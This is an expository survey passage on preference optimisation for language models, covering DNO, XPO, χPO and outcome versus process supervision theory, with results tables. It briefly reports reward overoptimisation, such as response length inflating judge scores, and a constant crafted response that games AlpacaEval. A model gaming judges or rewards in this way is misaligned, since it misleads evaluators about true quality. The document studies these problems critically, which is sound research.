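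The starting model was Orca-2.5, a version of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public set of about 60,000, which the team split into thirds for three rounds. A larger run used about 600,000 prompts and six rounds. On the benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4-Turbo judges a model's responses to 805 prompts against its own. The length-controlled score adjusts for the judge's bias toward long answers.

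| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.8% | 7.0% | 1,174 |
| More imitation of preferred responses | 11.6% | 8.0% | 1,420 |
| SPIN (teacher's response always counts as better) | 16.2% | 16.1% | 1,922 |
| DPO on the fixed dataset | 19.5% | 18.2% | 1,884 |
| DNO, three rounds | 22.6% | 25.0% | 2,228 |
| DNO, six rounds, ten times the prompts | 33.1% | 34.4% | 2,683 |

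The last result was a record for a model of this size in April 2024. The abstract reports a rise from 7% to 33%, but the first figure is a raw score and the second is length-controlled. The length-controlled score rose by 22 points. In the three-round comparison, ordinary DPO produced nearly three quarters of the length-controlled gain.

Results on other tests were weaker. On MT-Bench, where a model grades answers to 80 questions on a 10-point scale, the six-round model scored 6.97, barely above the starting model's 6.88. Rosset and colleagues trust AlpacaEval more because it has ten times as many prompts. After three rounds, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers, had fallen from 63.5% to 54.2%, although the average over six such tests rose slightly. The first round of training also lengthened responses to the training prompts from an average of 162 words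 to 671, and the second reduced them to 361. Rosset and colleagues call the jump wasted computation on "a spurious signal". The original DPO paper had left open how over-optimisation of a reward would appear in DPO, and this jump in length may be one form of it.

### What a model can show as a judge

GPT-4-Turbo served as teacher, grader, judge and opponent in these experiments. Its verdicts can be used to compare methods inexpensively under the same conditions, and can show that training moved the model towards responses GPT-4-Turbo rates highly, but not whether those responses became better or just more like GPT-4-Turbo's own. AlpacaEval's length-controlled scores correlate at 0.98 with rankings from human votes, but that correlation may not hold for a model trained on the judge's own grades.

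In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) independently rebuilt the practical method, using runs from 2024 with GPT-4o in all four roles. Over three rounds, the length-controlled win rate rose from 31.7% to 45.3% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 6.8% to 18.4% for a Mistral model, so the gains do not depend on Orca-2.5. They also do not depend entirely on GPT-4o's grades, because 62% of the gain for Llama and 82% for Mistral remained when larger open models of the same families did the grading. However, GPT-4o was still the judge, and the Mistral model's responses grew to more than five times their original length. Each result comes from a single run.

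Their tests of individual parts suggest that the teacher's responses matter. Without those responses, the Llama model's length-controlled score fell by about 7 points, but its raw score hardly changed. The size of the benefit therefore depends on the length adjustment, which Tsai and colleagues had not checked for such long responses. Varying the number of samples per prompt from one to seven made little difference.

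Recent research on judges is a reason to discount part of the gains. Tsai and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Li and colleagues, who found that judges favour models trained on data from a model related to the judge. Their measure of this bias averaged about 24% when the judge had generated the data, and 3–9% when the judge and the generator only shared a family. These figures come from other settings, so they can't be used to correct the DNO scores. Zheng and colleagues (2025) got a length-controlled score of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 with a program that returned the same specially crafted text to every prompt. A high score is therefore poor evidence of quality by itself, though this result doesn't show that the DNO models exploited the benchmark.

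Recent evidence is more favourable to DNO's training method. Tsai and colleagues report a 2025 finding by Lanchantin and colleagues that refreshing a model's samples only every few updates, much as DNO does, works about as well as continuous online training and much better than training on fixed data. But the original argument for general preferences is still untested. Tsai and colleagues did not examine cyclic preferences or ask people to compare the responses, and none of the benchmarks that Rosset and colleagues used isolates such cycles.

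## Theorems on training language models

Direct Nash Optimization and similar methods train a model largely on its own responses. This is a weakness if the model almost never gives the best response, because a judge can only choose among the responses it is given.

### Trying responses the starting model rarely gives

Xie, Foster and colleagues call this way of gathering data passive exploration in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024). They hope that feedback can eventually take models beyond human ability, since it is often easier to recognise a correct proof than to write one. But a model is unlikely to produce a new, correct proof by chance.

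"Exploratory Preference Optimization" shows how passive exploration fails in a problem with only two responses. Response A is worth 1, response B is worth 0.5, and the reference model gives A with probability e^(−1/(8β)), where β is the strength of the penalty for leaving that model. Online DPO, which explores passively, repeatedly draws two responses from the current model, gets a preference between them, adds it to the data and retrains. With β = 0.01, the reference model gives A about once in 270,000 tries, so there is a better than even chance that the first 90,000 rounds only compare B with B. The DPO loss on those comparisons is the same for every model, so training may leave the model where it started.

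Their method, XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss. In each round the current model writes one response and the reference model writes the other, ỹ. XPO then minimises

α Σ log π(ỹ|x) − Σ log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)] ).

The second sum is the ordinary DPO loss over all the comparisons so far. The first is smaller for a model that gives the reference model's responses less often. Probabilities add up to one, so such a model must give other responses more often. The DPO loss limits this by penalising any shift that contradicts the recorded preferences. In the two-response problem, the proof considers only two candidate models, the reference model and the ideal one, which nearly always gives A. After a single comparison of B with B, both have the same DPO loss, so the ideal model is chosen because its first sum is smaller.

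This is a form of optimism. For the ideal model, β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] equals r(x,y) − V(x), where V(x) is the highest average reward achievable on the prompt, after the penalty. For a fixed reward, a model that gives a response a lower probability implies a higher V(x), and so that better responses exist. XPO therefore favours models that imply a high achievable reward, much as GOLF, the algorithm in Xie's 2022 coverage paper, follows the value function that predicts the highest reward.

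After T rounds, the best of the models falls short of the ideal by at most the order of

(V_max + R_max) e^(2R_max) √(C_cov log(|Π|T/δ)/T),

up to logarithmic factors. R_max is the largest possible reward and Π is the set of candidate models. The theorem assumes that Π contains the ideal model, that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that no candidate's log-probability for a response differs from the reference model's by more than V_max/β. It also assumes that each action leads to one certain next state. Text satisfies this, because the next state is just the old text plus one more token (a word or part of a word).

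The bound has no factor of e^(1/β), which online DPO can't avoid in the two-response problem, but it may still be very large. C_cov here measures coverability over whole responses, and its only general upper limit is the number of possible responses, which is 10⁵⁰⁰ for 100-token responses with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The theorem is informative only if the candidate models are similar enough to keep C_cov far below that limit.

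The factor e^(2R_max) comes from the Bradley–Terry model. If two rewards differ by 5, people choose the better response 99.3% of the time, and such one-sided results contain little information about the size of the gap. For R_max = 5, the factor multiplies the data requirement by e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. Xie and colleagues note that all earlier guarantees of this kind have the same dependence. Their theorem also assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the loss, which they expect to become harder as β shrinks.

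Two other groups, led by Shicong Cen and Shenao Zhang, independently proposed similar exploration terms just before the XPO paper appeared. According to Xie and colleagues, Zhang's group gave no guarantee on the amount of data needed, and the guarantee from Cen's group covered only linear models and depended exponentially on the penalty strength.

### A preliminary test on Llama 3

Xie and colleagues tested XPO on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 over three rounds. They used the training pipeline of Hanze Dong and colleagues, in which a separate preference model, rather than people, compares the responses. The main baseline was the same procedure with α = 0, which is DPO repeated in rounds. They also compared XPO with Dong's final model, whose training used four times as many generated responses.

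| Test | Starting model | DPO, round 3 | XPO, round 3 | Dong's final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 9.1 | 27.3 | 29.4 | 31.7 |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 9.4 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 23.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 73.5 | 72.9 | 76.0 | 78.6 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 30.4 | 28.7 | 29.5 | 29.5 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 53.4 | 61.8 | 59.7 | 62.2 |

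XPO beat DPO by about two points on both chat tests. Xie and colleagues warn that these scores can vary by three or four points between training runs, so the gain may be noise. On GSM8K, XPO scored slightly above the starting model and DPO slightly below it. XPO scored lower than DPO on four other reasoning tests, by less than a point on three of them and by more on TruthfulQA.

The program also differed from the algorithm in the theorem. Both responses came from the current model, although the paper warns that this can prevent adequate exploration when β is small. The exploration term's weight, α, fell from 0.00001 in the first round to 0.000005 in the second and zero in the third, so the last round was plain DPO on the model's new responses. XPO trailed DPO on both chat tests in the first round, when the exploration term was strongest. It moved ahead in the second, perhaps because exploration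 takes time to improve results, but one run can't establish that. Benchmark scores also don't measure how often the model gave good responses that its reference model would rarely have given.

### Why the usual penalty is too weak

Exploration needs someone to judge new responses. With a fixed set of preferences, the danger is instead that the model moves towards responses whose rewards the data don't support. The estimated reward then keeps rising while the true quality falls, which researchers call overoptimisation. The usual safeguard is the KL penalty, β times the average of log(π/π_ref) over the trained model's responses.

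Huang, Zhan, Xie and colleagues argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) that the KL penalty is too weak because it grows only with the logarithm of π/π_ref, the ratio of a response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. If the reference model gives a response once in a million tries and the trained model always gives it, the penalty is only 13.8β, or 0.69 for β = 0.05, so overrating the response by 0.7 is enough to outweigh it. But the data needed to judge the response grow with the ratio itself, here a million. They measure coverage by C, the average of π/π_ref over responses drawn from π, and the chi-squared penalty grows in direct proportion to C.

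Their method, χPO, replaces the logarithm in the DPO loss with φ(z) = z + log z:

−log σ( βφ(π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − βφ(π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)) ).

It also caps the difference inside σ at ±2R_max. The new z comes from the chi-squared penalty. The logarithm remains because DPO's derivation requires every response to keep some probability, which a chi-squared penalty alone wouldn't ensure. The change matters most for large shifts in probability. With β = 0.05, a response has to become 485 million times as likely under DPO to imply a reward 1 higher than that of a response whose probability hasn't changed. Under χPO, it has to become about 18 times as likely.

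The paper illustrates the difference with four possible responses. The reference model gives a decent response half the time, and it gives two rare ones with probability 1/(2n) each, where n is the number of comparisons in the data. One rare response is excellent and the other is worthless, but the learner doesn't know which. With n = 100, there is a 13% chance that neither appears in the data. The learner then has no evidence to tell them apart and may pick the wrong one. In that case the two methods give these results for β = 0.05:

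| Response | True reward | Estimated reward | Reference | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.5% | 95% |
| Rare, excellent | 1 | 0 | 0.5% | ~0% | ~0% |
| Rare, worthless | 0 | 1 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 5% |
| Common, worthless | 0 | 0 | 49% | ~0% | ~0% |
| Average true reward | | | 0.26 | 0.002 | 0.47 |

Both methods use the same wrong reward estimate, but DPO produces a model far worse than the one it started from. DPO also makes the decent response much rarer, even though people in the data prefer that response to the common one. Other researchers had observed DPO lowering the probability of preferred responses in practice, and Huang and colleagues offer this example as one explanation.

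Raising β to 0.2 would help DPO here, because the model would then give the decent response 83% of the time. But a β that large also limits how much the model improves when the estimate is right, and Huang and colleagues show that no choice of β lets DPO improve with more data at a rate close to χPO's.

### What the chi-squared method guarantees

For any comparison model π*, χPO with a suitable β falls short of π*'s average reward by at most the order of

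V_max e^(2R_max) √(C log(|Π|/δ)/n),

where C is the coverage of π* alone. As with pessimism in Xie's offline work, the trained model therefore can't be much worse than the one that produced the data, given enough of it. Earlier bounds for DPO depend on the worst-covered model in the whole class. The new guarantee again needs the Bradley–Terry model, a class that contains the best model under the combined penalty, and a limit V_max on the reward differences that the candidates imply.

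The suitable β depends on C, which nobody knows in advance. Choosing β without knowing C gives an error bound proportional to C instead of √C, which is ten times as large for a model with C = 100.

An apparently simpler remedy is to add the XPO term to DPO with its sign reversed, which rewards imitation of the reference model. Huang and colleagues prove that this reliably produces pessimism only if the set of candidate models has a convexity property that language models lack. They call the result "rather surprising", since XPO reliably produces optimism without that condition.

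The experiments tested χPO on a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o judged the model's summaries against a baseline, and the results are averages over three runs.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
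| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The first row is the standard setting for DPO, and the two methods perform about equally there. χPO does better when training runs too long or the penalty is too small, as the theory predicts. The comparison somewhat favours χPO, because χPO applies the KL penalty at the same β and then adds another penalty. The results are good evidence that χPO tolerates bad settings, but not that it beats a well-tuned DPO.

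The guarantee doesn't extend to the cyclic preferences that motivated Direct Nash Optimization. To know that a response is hard to beat, a learner also needs data on its possible rivals. Huang and colleagues construct two problems in which the data cover an unbeatable policy well (the ratio is at most 2). On at least one of them, any given algorithm will learn a policy that some rival beats at least 53% of the time on average, however large the dataset. They also give a version of χPO that works in rounds and succeeds if, for every policy, the data cover a rival that does nearly as well against it as any other.

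### Rewarding each step or only the result

χPO and XPO both learn from judgments of whole responses. In a long piece of reasoning, a judge could instead mark every step, which is called process supervision. Marking only the result is outcome supervision. Step labels are expensive, but experiments by Jonathan Uesato and colleagues (2022) and Hunter Lightman and colleagues (2023) suggested that they were worth the cost for mathematical reasoning. More recently DeepSeek trained its R1 model directly on outcomes.

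In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) ask whether outcomes contain too little information or existing methods use that information poorly. They assume that the outcome is the sum of hidden step rewards. Their learner uses half of a fixed dataset to fit a reward function r̂ whose step rewards add up to the recorded totals. It then uses r̂ to fill in the missing step rewards in the other half, and passes the result to any offline RL algorithm that requires step rewards.

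The obvious objection is that errors can cancel. A fitted function might overrate one step and underrate the next, match every total in the data, and then fail on a policy that combines the steps differently. The standard way to rule this out requires coverage of whole trajectories, which brings back the curse of horizon. Jia and colleagues prove that coverage of individual states and actions is enough. For any policy π, the error in its estimated value is at most of the order of

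H^(3/2) √(C_π log(|R|/δ)/n),

where H is the number of steps and R is the set of candidate reward functions.

The proof uses the fact that, in this setting, the future depends on the past only through the current state:

1. Take a state that the logged trajectories often pass through. Some reach it by one route and some by another, and what follows doesn't depend on the route.
2. If the fitting error before that state varied widely between routes, the later steps couldn't reliably cancel it, and the totals would be wrong. Since the totals fit well, the error before the state must be nearly constant. The same holds for the error after it.
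3. States where this fails must be rare in the data. A new policy visits them at most C_π times as often, so they are rare for it too.
4. The new policy therefore moves almost entirely through states where the errors are under control, and its total error is small.

In the earlier example of two actions and 20 steps, covering whole trajectories multiplied the data requirement by about a million. The new bound multiplies it by 2 × 20³, or 16,000, leaving aside constants. For ten steps, the old factor is 1,024, which is smaller than the new factor of 2,000.

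Jia and colleagues conclude that the observed gap between the two kinds of supervision, "if any", probably comes from the algorithms. The theorem makes that plausible but doesn't rule out other explanations. A factor of H³ is considered modest in this kind of theory, but for 20 steps it is 8,000, which matters to someone paying for labels. The assumption about outcomes also matters, because a solution can reach the right answer through a faulty step, and a label on that step then contains information that the final answer doesn't.

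For language models, if the state is all the text so far, two responses never return to the same state once they diverge. Coverage of states and actions is then essentially the same as coverage of whole responses, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge in their analysis of DPO. Outcome supervision is still no harder than process supervision up to a power of H, but both may need an enormous amount of data. The exponential saving applies to problems such as robotics, where different histories can lead to the same state.

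### Turning outcomes into step rewards

Developers often avoid paying for step labels by having a model μ finish a partial solution many times and counting the successes. Jia and colleagues prove that one common way of using these counts is unsound. Suppose a first step L leads to success 60% of the time whatever comes next. Another first step, R, always leads to success if the second step is right, but μ usually gets that second step wrong and so succeeds only 10% of the time after R.

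If each step's reward is the success rate after it (the Q-function), L earns 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 and R, followed by the right second step, earns 0.1 + 1 = 1.1. Training then favours L, the worse choice. Rewarding the change in the success rate, called the advantage, fixes this. If μ picks L and R equally often, its success rate at the start is 35%. L then earns 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 and R earns −0.25 + 0.9 = 0.65, so training favours R. In general, a policy's advantages add up to its true value minus μ's, so the policy with the highest total is the best, however poor μ is. Jia and colleagues construct a case where training on Q-functions instead produces a policy that loses at least a third of the maximum reward. Their guarantee for advantages still requires accurate advantage estimates on data that cover every policy.

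### Exploring with only a final score

The offline theorem assumes that someone has already collected suitable data. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) study a learner that must gather its own data and sees only the total reward of each attempt. Their algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best using on the order of C_cov d H³/ε² attempts, where d measures the complexity of the function classes. That is only about H times as many as GOLF needs with a reward at every step. Like GOLF, the algorithm needs Bellman completeness, but for every candidate reward function.

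The algorithm is optimistic, and it chooses the value function and the step rewards together. Chen and colleagues show that the simpler approach of fitting the rewards first, as is common in RLHF, and then exploring can trap the learner, because it follows the fitted rewards to places where it gathers no useful data and so never corrects the mistake. For each step h, their algorithm also makes one attempt that follows the new policy up to h and a fixed reference policy afterwards.

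When each action has only one possible result, as in text generation, a much simpler version of the algorithm works. The reward for a step then equals the value before it minus the value after it, so a value function alone predicts the total reward. This version needs neither a separate reward model nor completeness, though the proven data requirement rises from H³ to H⁴. The main algorithm also extends to preferences between pairs of attempts, with a similar guarantee under the Bradley–Terry model.

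Outcomes aren't always enough, however. Chen and colleagues construct a family of problems with only two steps, where the rewards depend on d unknown numbers. The learner already knows how the environment responds to its actions. With a reward after each step, existing algorithms need on the order of d²/ε² attempts. With only the total reward, the number of attempts any algorithm needs grows exponentially with d. This is because adding the rewards together hides their structure, so the learner has to search for a reward that is zero for almost every action.

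This is consistent with the positive result because C_cov is very large in these problems. Learners with step rewards succeed there by exploiting the form of the reward function rather than by covering the environment. So outcome and process supervision are nearly equivalent when coverage limits learning, but they can differ greatly when the step rewards have a simple form that a learner could exploit if it saw them.
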